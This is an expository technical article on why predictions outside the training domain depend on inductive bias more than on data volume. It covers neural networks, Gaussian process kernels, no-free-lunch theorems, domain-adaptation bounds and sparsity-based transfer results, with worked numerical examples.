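# Why inductive bias limits generalisation beyond the training data in deep networks and Gaussian processes

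## What a model assumes when it predicts beyond its data

In supervised learning, an algorithm takes examples of inputs paired with outputs and returns a function that predicts the output for new inputs. Deep neural networks are the best-known method of this kind. Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models common in engineering and the sciences, are another. The examples constrain the function at the inputs they contain. At other inputs, its predictions also depend, sometimes heavily, on the learning method. Researchers call the method's contribution its inductive bias.

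Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and every target is 0. The constant function 0, the wave sin(πx) and the polynomial x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) all fit these four examples.

| Function | x = 0, 1, 2, 3 | x = 0.5 | x = 3.5 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sin(πx) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) | 0 | −0.94 | 6.56 | 24 |

More examples at integer values of x do not determine which function is correct. A fifth example at x = 4, again with target 0, rules out the polynomial, but multiplying it by (x−4) gives a new one that fits all five. The wave sin(πx) is 0 at every integer, so after a million more integer points it still fits exactly as well as the constant does, and so do 2 sin(πx) and −50 sin(πx). A single example at x = 0.5 with target 0 rules out all three waves, though not sin(2πx), which is also 0 at the half-integers.

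Almost anyone would bet on the constant, but the four points alone give no reason to. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a similar puzzle using whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. The functions x and x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) both give outputs 4, 8 and 11 at inputs 4, 8 and 11, but at input 0 they give 0 and 9. The usual defence of the straight line is that it comes from a small family, so its fit is less likely to be luck. This arithmetic has 361 straight lines and 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But there are also only 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x², and the rival is one of them. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built the cubic family after looking at the data, but they reply that the two families are formally symmetric however anyone came by them, and that only a prior preference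 for straight lines makes one look natural and the other contrived. Preferring the lowest degree is not a safe general rule either, because it does very badly on the function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, even though that function is very simple.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with two simple methods. Linear regression assumes that the output is a linear function of the input, while nearest-neighbour regression assumes that the output at a new point resembles the outputs at the closest known points. Both methods fit the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) perfectly, but at x = 10 linear regression predicts 10 and regression on the single nearest neighbour predicts 3.

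### Inside and outside the training domain

The training domain is the region of inputs that the training data cover. Interpolation is prediction inside this region (in-domain), and extrapolation is prediction outside it (out-of-domain). In the integer example, the training domain runs from 0 to 3, so a prediction at 3.5 is an extrapolation.

Drawing the boundary is harder in general. One option is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every training input. On a line, this is the interval from the lowest input to the highest. The hull becomes nearly useless with many input dimensions. As *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) explains, the number of points needed to fill it out grows exponentially with the dimension, so almost every new point lands outside. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) instead uses the support of the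 training distribution, meaning the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, counts a system as in-domain if the model turns out to predict it accurately. That may suit a chemist who needs accurate predictions, but it can't be used to test whether models fail out-of-domain, because they would fail there by definition. That test needs a boundary based on the inputs alone.

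Interpolation also depends on inductive bias. At x = 1.5, in the middle of the interval, the wave gives −1 and the constant gives 0. The four integers therefore cover the interval if we assume that the function changes slowly between neighbours, but not if we allow a wave that repeats every two units. Interpolation needs a weaker bias than extrapolation, though. Some smoothness is enough, and the more densely the data fill the interval, the less smoothness we have to assume. Denser data between 0 and 3 do not help in the same way at x = 10 unless a further assumption links the two regions.

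Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the training and test distributions. If a classifier trains mostly on daytime photographs, with a few taken at night, and half its test photographs are night scenes, the distribution has shifted, but the classifier need not extrapolate because it has seen both kinds. Much work on shift is limited to such cases. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that one standard approach assumes the test support lies inside the training support. For extrapolation, where the test points lie matters more than how often each occurs. The error guarantees in *Into the danger zone* (2026), for instance, depend only on the support of the test distribution.

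"More data" can mean greater volume (the number of examples) or greater coverage (the regions and directions of the input space that the examples reach). In the integer example, a million more integers would increase volume but leave the gaps between integers uncovered, while one point at 0.5 would settle the question.

More training data does reduce error inside the training region. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by fitting the curve x² with small neural networks. The output of these networks is a chain of straight segments, and the architecture allowed at most twelve joints. As the number of evenly spaced training points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell about eightfold, from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of joints in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the gain came from putting the joints in better places. Beyond the outermost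 joint, the output continues in a straight line, no matter how many training points were used.

In many dimensions, even an enormous dataset can leave most of the region it spans thinly covered. Rocha and colleagues point out that keeping the error of such a piecewise fit below ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces in d dimensions. For ε = 0.01, that is about ten pieces in one dimension and about ten billion in ten dimensions, constant factors aside. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, accordingly list coverage as a separate requirement for extrapolation, alongside a representation of the inputs that matches the true rule and a class of models able to express that rule.

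### How a neural network predicts

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear activation function to each result. In symbols, hₗ = φ(Wₗhₗ₋₁), where hₗ is the output of layer l, Wₗ its weights (including a constant offset), φ the activation function, and h₀ the network's input. A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The networks in the x² experiment produced straight segments because they used ReLU.

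Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets, for example by the mean squared difference, and gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps: w ← w − η∇R(w). Here w is the list of all weights, R(w) is the loss on the training data, ∇R(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples. The trained network applies the same fixed formula to every input, and the number it returns does not indicate whether the input is near the training examples or far from all of them.

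The designer of a deep network makes assumptions about the true function through design choices, without writing them down. The most visible choice is the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, which amounts to assuming that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites evidence that the choice of activation function also changes how strongly a network favours simple functions, and describes a search for activation functions that suit particular tasks better than the usual ones.

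It is less clear how much of the bias towards simplicity comes from training. Many explanations attribute it to gradient descent, but *Neural Redshift* (2024) found a form of it, a preference for functions that vary slowly, in common architectures with random weights, before any training. This suggests that at least part of the bias comes from the architecture and the initialisation, the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. As a network grows very wide, its training under gradient descent approaches a simpler method described completely by a single function, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes that the network's inductive bias in this limit follows from the kernel at initialisation.

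The optimiser, the variant of gradient descent used in training, is another source of a model's assumptions. The loss of a deep network has many minima, and different optimisers can end in different ones. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that researchers should choose optimisers to build in assumptions deliberately, as they already do with architecture. In the experiments on financial time series in *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), the optimiser determined which near-optimal function training selected, even where the test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

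The form in which data reach the network is the most easily overlooked source of inductive bias. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on sin(x) between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. With x as the input, its relative error was 0.3% in-domain and 155.9% out-of-domain. With sin x and cos x as the two inputs, the same architecture had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. These inputs build in the assumption that the function repeats. They also map every test point to a position on the unit circle that the training data already cover, so extrapolation in x becomes interpolation in the new coordinates. The input format therefore supplied the main feature of the answer, but the training error did not indicate which format was better.

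### How a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions whose assumptions are explicit. Rasmussen and Williams, in *Regression*, a chapter of their 2006 textbook, define it by one property: the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify a GP completely. The mean function m(x) gives the expected value at each input, and the kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs x and x′ are assumed to be related. Together they define the prior, which is the distribution over functions before any data are observed. Conditioning on the data gives the posterior.

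With m(x) = 0, the posterior at a new input x∗ is a Gaussian with

mean: k(x∗, X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹y

variance: k(x∗, x∗) − k(x∗, X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹k(X, x∗)

X stands for the n training inputs and y for the column of their observed targets. The row k(x∗, X) contains the kernel values between the new input x∗ and each training input, and k(X, x∗) is the same list written as a column. K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between every pair of training inputs. The model treats each observed target as the true value plus random noise of variance σ². I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and the superscript −1 means matrix inverse.

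The predictive mean is the sum of αᵢk(xᵢ, x∗) over the training points, where α is the column vector [K + σ²I]⁻¹y. Each training point therefore contributes a copy of the kernel, centred on that point and scaled by its weight αᵢ. The predictive variance is the prior variance k(x∗, x∗) minus a reduction due to the data. It doesn't contain y, so for a given kernel and noise level the error bars depend on where the observations lie, not on their values.

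For a GP with mean function m, *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (Lin, 2025) gives the prediction at x∗ as m(x∗) + k(x∗, X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹(y − m(X)). The second term corrects m using its errors on the training data. The targets at the four integer points are all 0, so with m(x) = 0 the correction is 0 and the prediction is 0 everywhere, whatever the kernel. The function sin(πx) and the polynomial are also 0 at those points, so the correction is again 0 when either is the mean function, and the predictions at 3.5 are −1 and 6.56 respectively. The data, kernel and error bars are the same in all three cases.

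Most users set m to zero or to the average of the targets, so the model's assumptions come mainly from the kernel. A standard kernel is the squared exponential, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. In the integer example, with a zero mean function and no noise, ℓ = 1 gives a standard deviation of 0.36 at x = 3.5, so the wave's value of −1 is nearly three standard deviations from the prediction. With ℓ = 0.3 the standard deviation is 0.97, so −1 is only about one standard deviation away. How plausible the wave is under the model therefore depends on the length-scale, which the user or the software has to choose.

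Software for Gaussian processes (GPs) usually chooses the kernel's parameters by making the observed targets as probable as possible under the prior. The *Gaussian Processes* guide for scikit-learn, a Python library, describes this method. The data can adjust the inductive bias this way, but only within the form of kernel the user supplied. That form often determines how well a GP extrapolates. In *Provable and scalable quantum Gaussian processes for quantum learning* (2026), 15 training points in a narrow region were enough for a GP to interpolate, but it could extrapolate only with a kernel that reflected the structure of the quantum system.

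### What universal approximation leaves open

The universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved in the late 1980s, concerns continuous functions on a compact set K, which here means a bounded region that includes its edges. For any such function f and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network g with |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every x in K. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) gives this formal version and adds that it involves no extrapolation beyond K.

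The universal approximation theorem also implies that a close fit on K does not determine a network's predictions outside it. Take two continuous functions that both equal f on K but differ by 1,000 at some point outside it. Applied to a larger region containing K and that point, the theorem guarantees a network within ε of each function. These two networks match f almost perfectly on K but disagree by nearly 1,000 at the outside point. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that gradient descent will find it, and Arbel and colleagues add that the network may have to be exponentially large in the number of input dimensions.

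Polynomial and kernel methods also need assumptions to extrapolate. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) divide the mean squared error on a region outside the data by the mean squared error on the training region, and consider the largest value this ratio can take when the error function belongs to a given class. If the class contains every function, the ratio is infinite, because a function can be arbitrarily close to zero on the training region and arbitrarily large beyond it. To get a finite bound, Wei and colleagues have to introduce an inductive bias by restricting the class, for instance to polynomials of a fixed degree.

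### The claim under test

The claim is that predictions outside the training domain depend more on inductive bias than on the amount of data, both for deep networks and for kernel methods such as GPs. The integer example makes this plausible, and the no-free-lunch theorems make a related general point about the average performance of learners over all possible functions. Neither shows how far the claim holds for the networks and kernels people use on the problems they care about.

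New data can turn extrapolation into interpolation if they cover a new region, which is different from adding volume. This is consistent with the claim that inductive bias limits generalisation beyond the training data. Some assumptions also come from data outside the problem at hand. For example, a prior-data fitted network (PFN) is a transformer that trains on many synthetic datasets and then predicts on a new dataset in one pass. Its inductive bias comes largely from the synthetic datasets, so data volume may still matter a great deal, though indirectly.

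## Proofs that data alone cannot settle out-of-domain predictions

The puzzle of the integer points is a version of David Hume's eighteenth-century question about what justifies expecting past patterns to continue. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) sets out his argument in two steps. Logic alone cannot show that reasoning from past patterns will succeed, because its failure would involve no contradiction. Its past success cannot show this either, because treating past success as a sign of future success is the same kind of reasoning.

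In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman added that it isn't even clear which pattern to continue. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) retells his puzzle with a made-up colour, "grue", which means green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Grue looks contrived, but people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date, then green) would need a date to define "green".

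Suppose someone initially thinks emeralds are a million times more likely to be green than grue. Both hypotheses predict every emerald observed before 2030 equally well, so by Bayes's rule the odds remain a million to one however many of those emeralds the person sees. The observations rule out red and yellow, but they provide no evidence for choosing between green and grue, which make different predictions for 2031.

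*The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) argues that a procedure that uses only data cannot succeed in all circumstances. A learning procedure also needs an inductive bias, which determines where it does well and where it does badly. This is now a basic principle of machine learning.

### Counting the possible answers

With a finite number of inputs, the argument can be made by counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal is tasty from three yes/no features (hot, bright, smelly). There are eight possible bowls and therefore 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. After tasting six bowls, a learner can rule out all but four of these labellings, one for each way of labelling the remaining two bowls.

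| True labels of the two untasted bowls | Error of a learner that guesses no, no | Error of a learner that guesses no, yes |
|---|---|---|
| no, no | 0 | 1/2 |
| no, yes | 1/2 | 0 |
| yes, no | 1/2 | 1 |
| yes, yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any other guess gives the same four errors in a different order. If all six bowls so far tasted bad, a learner that predicts two more bad ones and a learner that predicts two good ones both have an average error of one half. Tasting a seventh bowl leaves two possibilities for the eighth, and any guess is right in one and wrong in the other, so the average error is still one half. With twenty binary features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a learner that has seen a million of them still has an average error of one half on the other 48,576.

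If the learner remembers what it tasted, more data lowers its average error over all eight bowls, from 1/8 after six bowls to 1/16 after seven. The average falls only because fewer bowls remain untasted, and the learner still has no information about those.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result, known as a no-free-lunch theorem, for off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs that did not occur in training. If every possible rule connecting inputs to labels has equal weight, every learning algorithm has the same expected off-training-set error, whatever the size of the training set, as long as some inputs remain unseen. With two labels, that error is 1/2. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, even if the rule is partly random.

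The proof depends on a single step, which *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) isolates.

If all rules are equally likely, the labels already seen do not change the probability of any label for an unseen input x: P(f(x) = y | seen labels) = P(f(x) = y) = 1/|Y|, where f is the true rule and |Y| is the number of possible labels. Every guess is then wrong with probability (|Y| − 1)/|Y|.

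Cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning algorithms, holds back part of the data, tests each candidate on that part and keeps the one with the lowest error. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the highest. Wolpert showed that, loosely speaking, each method outperforms the other under equally many possible underlying rules. A low training error, a simple class of functions and a large training set together do not guarantee a low off-training-set error either. Wolpert's *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* applies the same point to practice, arguing that anyone who fits a function to a training set and trusts it elsewhere is assuming something about the physical universe.

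The equality holds for zero-one loss, which counts each prediction as right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) notes that other losses, such as squared error, allow some distinctions between learners in advance. For labels 0 and 1, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while one that commits to 0 or 1 averages 0.5. Most regression with networks and GPs uses squared error, so the equality does not hold exactly there. But the first learner's advantage comes from answering midway between the labels, which requires no data.

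The theorem also applies to unseen inputs surrounded by training inputs. It assumes that all rules are equally likely, so neighbouring inputs carry no information about the output at an unseen input, and interpolation is as hopeless as extrapolation. In practice interpolation usually works, so a useful theory has to take into account how the training and test inputs are related.

### A bound on the error under a new distribution

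Domain adaptation is the problem of training on one distribution, the source, and predicting on another, the target. An example is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then has to work for a new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the target error of any classifier h that the learner can choose from its class H:

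ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target. The joint error λ is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in H achieves. The divergence D(S, T) is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

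1. On the target, h errs at most as often as h* errs plus as often as h and h* disagree.
2. The rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most ½D.
3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

More labelled source data lets the learner find a classifier whose source error ε_S(h) is close to the lowest that H allows. More unlabelled data from both distributions improves the estimate of D. Estimating D from m′ unlabelled inputs per distribution adds 4√((2v log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′) to the bound, which then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. For v = 10 and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.57 with 10,000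 inputs and about 0.07 with a million.

So the sampling term goes to zero, but D and λ do not change, because they depend only on the two distributions and on H. A million more emails from the existing users would give a more precise estimate of the gap to the new user but would not narrow it.

The designer can change D and λ by choosing a different H, but adding classifiers to H to lower λ can also raise D, and never lowers it. Suppose H contains every function, the same rule labels both distributions, and the distributions share no inputs. Then λ is 0, but D takes its maximum value of 2, and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 1. The bound is therefore informative out-of-domain only if H excludes some functions, which means the learner has an inductive bias.

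### Two worlds with the same training data

An upper bound can be loose, so it does not prove that the divergence and joint error terms are unavoidable. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learner can avoid them in general. The result covers any algorithm that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, however many it is given. A small divergence and a small joint error together are enough for learning. If only one of them is small, learning can fail even under covariate shift, which means that the same input has the same label probabilities in both distributions.

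The case without a small joint error uses closely spaced points on a line. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points. The learner chooses among thresholds, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Because the points alternate, thresholds barely distinguish the two distributions, and packing the points more tightly makes the divergence as small as we like. The target points could all have label 0 or all have label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, since no point belongs to both distributions.

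The learner sees the same data in both worlds. Whatever classifier it returns, its target errors in the two worlds add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. For every learner and every pair of sample sizes, there is therefore a labelling for which the target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Larger samples don't help, because the learner never gets the examples that would distinguish the worlds. The construction closely resembles the wave that is 0 at every integer.

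Ben-David and colleagues show that giving more weight to the training examples most like the target can increase error. In their example, the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and labelled 1 except on a short stretch near the right end, and the target is the sliver just beyond that stretch. Ordinary training with thresholds predicts 0 on the sliver, while re-weighted training predicts 1. With the same training data, re-weighting therefore cuts the error from near 1 to near 0 if the target labels are 1, and raises it from near 0 to near 1 if they are 0. The second case violates covariate shift because the source labels the sliver 1, but alternating source and target points on the sliver restores it.

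### Where more data does help

These results do not rule out generalisation in the common case where the training data cover the test region sparsely. Aaronson and colleagues measure this coverage by ρ, the smallest ratio of an event's training probability to its test probability, over all events with a test probability of at least ε. If a classifier is wrong on a share ε of the test inputs, it must be wrong on at least a share ρε of the training inputs, so a large enough training set will very likely contain inputs it gets wrong. The number of examples that guarantees a test error below ε is proportional to 1/(ερ), up to a logarithmic factor.

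Suppose that, for the photograph classifier described earlier, night scenes are 1% of the training photographs and half of the test photographs, but the two sets otherwise look alike. Then ρ is 0.02, and the guarantee needs roughly fifty times as many photographs as it would without the shift. If night scenes are 0.01% of the training set, it needs roughly five thousand times as many. Enough data can make up for the shift in both cases, but if there are no night scenes in training, ρ is 0 and the guarantee disappears however many daytime photographs there are.

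### What makes a transfer theorem work

Aaronson and colleagues then prove a guarantee that does extend to regions without any training data. Their inputs have n features, and a function is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. They assume that the true rule f is k-sparse and that the learner considers only k-sparse hypotheses. Suppose the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ C · (v + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

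where C is a constant and v is now the VC dimension of the hypotheses on any fixed set of k features. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse hypothesis h that fits all the training examples has an error of at most ε. This holds on the training distribution and on every test distribution that matches it on the features that f or h uses. There are at most 2k of these, and all the other features can change in any way.

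The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter. It grows slowly with the number of features, from about 21 for a thousand to about 41 for a million when k = 3.

The proof has two parts, and only the first uses data. A 1989 result by Blumer and colleagues shows that, with enough examples, any hypothesis h that fits them all has low error on the training distribution, meaning that it rarely disagrees with the target function f. The second part carries this over to the test distribution. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features they use, so if those features have the same joint distribution in testing as in training, the probability of disagreement is exactly the same. This equality holds regardless of the number of examples.

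Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. Let x₁ be 1 for a dog, and let x₂ be 1 if the pixel is yellow. The hypotheses x₁ and "x₁ XOR x₂", which reverses the answer whenever the pixel is yellow, fit the training data equally well, and adding more photographs with red pixels would not change that. If all the test photographs have a yellow pixel, the XOR hypothesis is wrong every time. With k = 1 the learner cannot choose the XOR hypothesis, and the theorem guarantees a low error. With k = 2 it can, and the guarantee does not cover that hypothesis because it uses a feature that changed.

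The same example makes the earlier domain-adaptation bound useless if H contains both hypotheses. They disagree exactly when the pixel is yellow, which never happens in training and always happens in testing, so D is 2. Aaronson and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of that approach, since nobody expects a real classifier to fail because of one pixel. Removing the XOR hypothesis and every other hypothesis that uses the pixel reduces D to 0. In both frameworks, then, the guarantee depends on excluding hypotheses that the data can't rule out.

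Sparsity also gives a partial answer to Goodman. If the features are the time and whether the stone is an emerald, "green" uses one feature and "grue" uses two. But if the features are time and grueness, "green" needs both. The answer therefore assumes that the features are the right ones. To relax this assumption, Aaronson and colleagues prove a version in which f and h can depend on any k weighted combinations of the inputs. The transfer argument is the same, but learning needs more data. For a broad family that includes ReLU classifiers, the k log n term becomes roughly kn, which is 3,000 rather than 21 for k = 3 and a thousand inputs. The family must still be restricted in some way, because a single square wave, applied along any direction the learner chooses, can fit every labelling of arbitrarily many points and so has infinite VC dimension.

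Aaronson and colleagues also tried the idea on US census data. They trained a linear classifier on 2024 records from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested it on 58,797 records from Texas. The data had 711 columns, many not obviously relevant to income. A penalty on the weights controlled how many columns the classifier used, while the amount of training data stayed the same.

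| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Between 102 and 702 columns, balanced accuracy, which counts both income groups equally, barely changed in California but fell by more than nine points in Texas. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly. The theorem requires a match on the joint distribution of the relevant columns, but Aaronson and colleagues compared the two states one column at a time, and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses.

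### Does no-free-lunch average over absurd worlds?

Many researchers dismiss Wolpert's theorem because it gives equal weight to every rule, and almost all rules are noise. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* points out that, under this weighting, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this objection precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs them. Random data are almost always incompressible, and the chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues used this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, under which no model of bounded size can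 do appreciably better than guessing on random labels once the dataset is large enough.

Real labels, however, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues encoded them using a trained network's predicted probabilities, then added the length of a compressed description of the network. On most of their tabular datasets and on two standard image datasets, the total was far shorter than a plain list of the labels. Networks also seem to be biased towards simple data. Image networks still generalised when trained on table rows laid out as images, with one pixel per entry, and language models with random weights produced simpler sequences than chance would. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a bias towards simplicity can serve many fields, and that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about how to build models.

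I find this persuasive against the idea that every problem needs its own specialised algorithm.

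## Exact results for Gaussian processes and other kernel methods

The no-free-lunch theorems average over every possible rule, and the domain-adaptation results concern the worst case. Gaussian processes allow a more direct check because their posterior formulas give the prediction and its error bar at any distance from the data. Duvenaud explains in *The Kernel Cookbook* that some GP software deliberately has no default kernel because the kernel "determines almost all the generalization properties" of the model. A few lines of algebra confirm this for predictions far from the data.

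### Why a squared-exponential GP returns to its prior mean

Suppose a GP with mean function 0 and a squared-exponential kernel (length-scale 1, variance 1) has one noiseless observation, y = 2 at x = 0. The matrix K is then the single number 1, so the observation's weight α is 2. At distance r from the observation, the predictive mean is 2 exp(−r²/2) and the predictive variance is 1 − exp(−r²).

The table compares this GP with two others conditioned on the same observation. One has the linear kernel 1 + xx′, which gives straight lines with a random intercept and slope. The other has the periodic kernel exp(−2 sin²(πr/2)), which gives functions that repeat every two units. Each entry is the predictive mean plus or minus one standard deviation.

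| Distance from x = 0 | Squared exponential | Linear | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 ± 0.80 | 2 ± 1 | 0.27 ± 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.27 ± 0.99 | 2 ± 2 | 2 ± 0 |
| 3 | 0.02 ± 1.00 | 2 ± 3 | 0.27 ± 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 2 ± 100 | 2 ± 0 |

At distance 3, the squared-exponential GP has almost returned to its prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It returns to its prior far from any fixed dataset. The predictive mean at x∗ is the sum of αᵢk(xᵢ, x∗), and the weights αᵢ depend only on the training data. If the nearest training point is at distance r, no kernel value in the sum exceeds exp(−r²/2ℓ²). As x∗ moves away, every term therefore goes to zero, and so does the reduction in variance. More data changes the weights and can change how far away the GP returns to its prior, but it doesn't change the prior.

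With a linear kernel, a second observation, y = 4 at x = 1, determines the line 2 + 2x, so the GP predicts 202 at x = 100 with no uncertainty. With a squared-exponential kernel, the GP still predicts 0 ± 1 there.

The number of observations also matters more under the linear kernel. Suppose the line must pass through the origin (kernel xx′) and every observation is at x = 1, with noise of variance 0.1. The standard deviation at x = 100 is about 30 after one observation and about 3 after a hundred. More data in one place therefore improves a distant prediction if the function is a straight line. If the function bends beyond x = 1, the extra observations still shrink the standard deviation even though the prediction is wrong.

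*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that, far from the data, the error band of a squared-exponential GP is just the prior band. Its width is often a safeguard, but the band is too narrow if the prior variance is too small, for instance because the software fitted that variance to training data that do not represent the function's scale elsewhere.

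One suggested remedy is a kernel from the Matérn family, which has adjustable smoothness and whose simplest member is exp(−r/ℓ). With the single observation above, this simplest kernel gives a mean of 0.10 at distance 3 instead of 0.02, so the prediction still returns to the prior mean, but more slowly. Another remedy is a polynomial mean function, which changes the prior mean that the GP returns to.

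Physicists face this choice when they estimate parton distributions, which describe how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. In *Gaussian Processes for Inferring Parton Distributions* (2025), the scale of the prior sets the width of the uncertainty band wherever the data leave the function unconstrained. Fitting can push that scale towards zero, most often when the physicists also tune the mean function and it already matches the data well. This forces the estimate onto the prior mean, with a narrow uncertainty band around it.

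### The error formula under distribution shift

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average error over a test distribution, whereas these examples concern single predictions. Kernel regression minimises the squared error on the training data plus a penalty of strength λ on functions that the kernel disfavours. Its solution is the posterior mean of a GP with noise variance λ.

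The formula starts from the kernel's eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂ and so on. These are functions that the kernel, averaged over the training distribution p, only rescales:

∫ p(x′) k(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) dx′ = ηᵢ φᵢ(x)

The eigenvalue ηᵢ measures how heavily the kernel weights the eigenfunction φᵢ. On the training distribution, each eigenfunction has a mean square of 1, and the product of any two different ones averages zero. The target function is a sum of the eigenfunctions with coefficients aᵢ.

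After n examples, the average fitted function still lacks a part of each coefficient:

uᵢ = aᵢ · κ / (nηᵢ + κ)

Here κ is an effective regularisation strength that solves κ = λ + κ Σ ηᵢ/(nηᵢ + κ), so the sample size n enters through the product nηᵢ. With κ held at 0.01 for simplicity, ten examples leave about 1% of a component with ηᵢ = 0.1 unlearned, but 91% of a component with ηᵢ = 0.0001. A thousand examples reduce that 91% to 9%. If ηᵢ = 0, none of the coefficient is learned, however large n is.

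The test distribution enters through the overlap matrix O, whose entry Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢφⱼ over test inputs. With no shift, O is the identity matrix. Rearranged slightly, the formula of Canatar and colleagues for the average test error is

E = Σᵢⱼ uᵢOᵢⱼuⱼ + [g′/(1 − g)] · (Σᵢ uᵢ² + s²)

where s² is the variance of the label noise, g = n Σ ηᵢ²/(nηᵢ + κ)², and g′ is the same sum with each term multiplied by Oᵢᵢ. The first part is the unlearned remainder of the target, measured on the test distribution. The second comes from the random choice of training examples and from noise in their labels.

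An eigenfunction has a mean square of 1 on the training inputs but can be very large elsewhere, in which case its entry in O is large too. A remainder that is negligible in-domain can then dominate the error out-of-domain. This amplification depends on the kernel and the two distributions, not on n.

Distribution shift can also reduce the error. Canatar and colleagues took 1,000 handwritten eights and nines from the MNIST image dataset and searched for test distributions that would minimise or maximise the error. They found both, and the predicted learning curves matched experiments with kernel regression and with ReLU networks 2,000 units wide. But the search only changed how often each image appeared, so the training distribution could also produce every test image. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and it applies to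 neural networks only where they behave like kernel methods.

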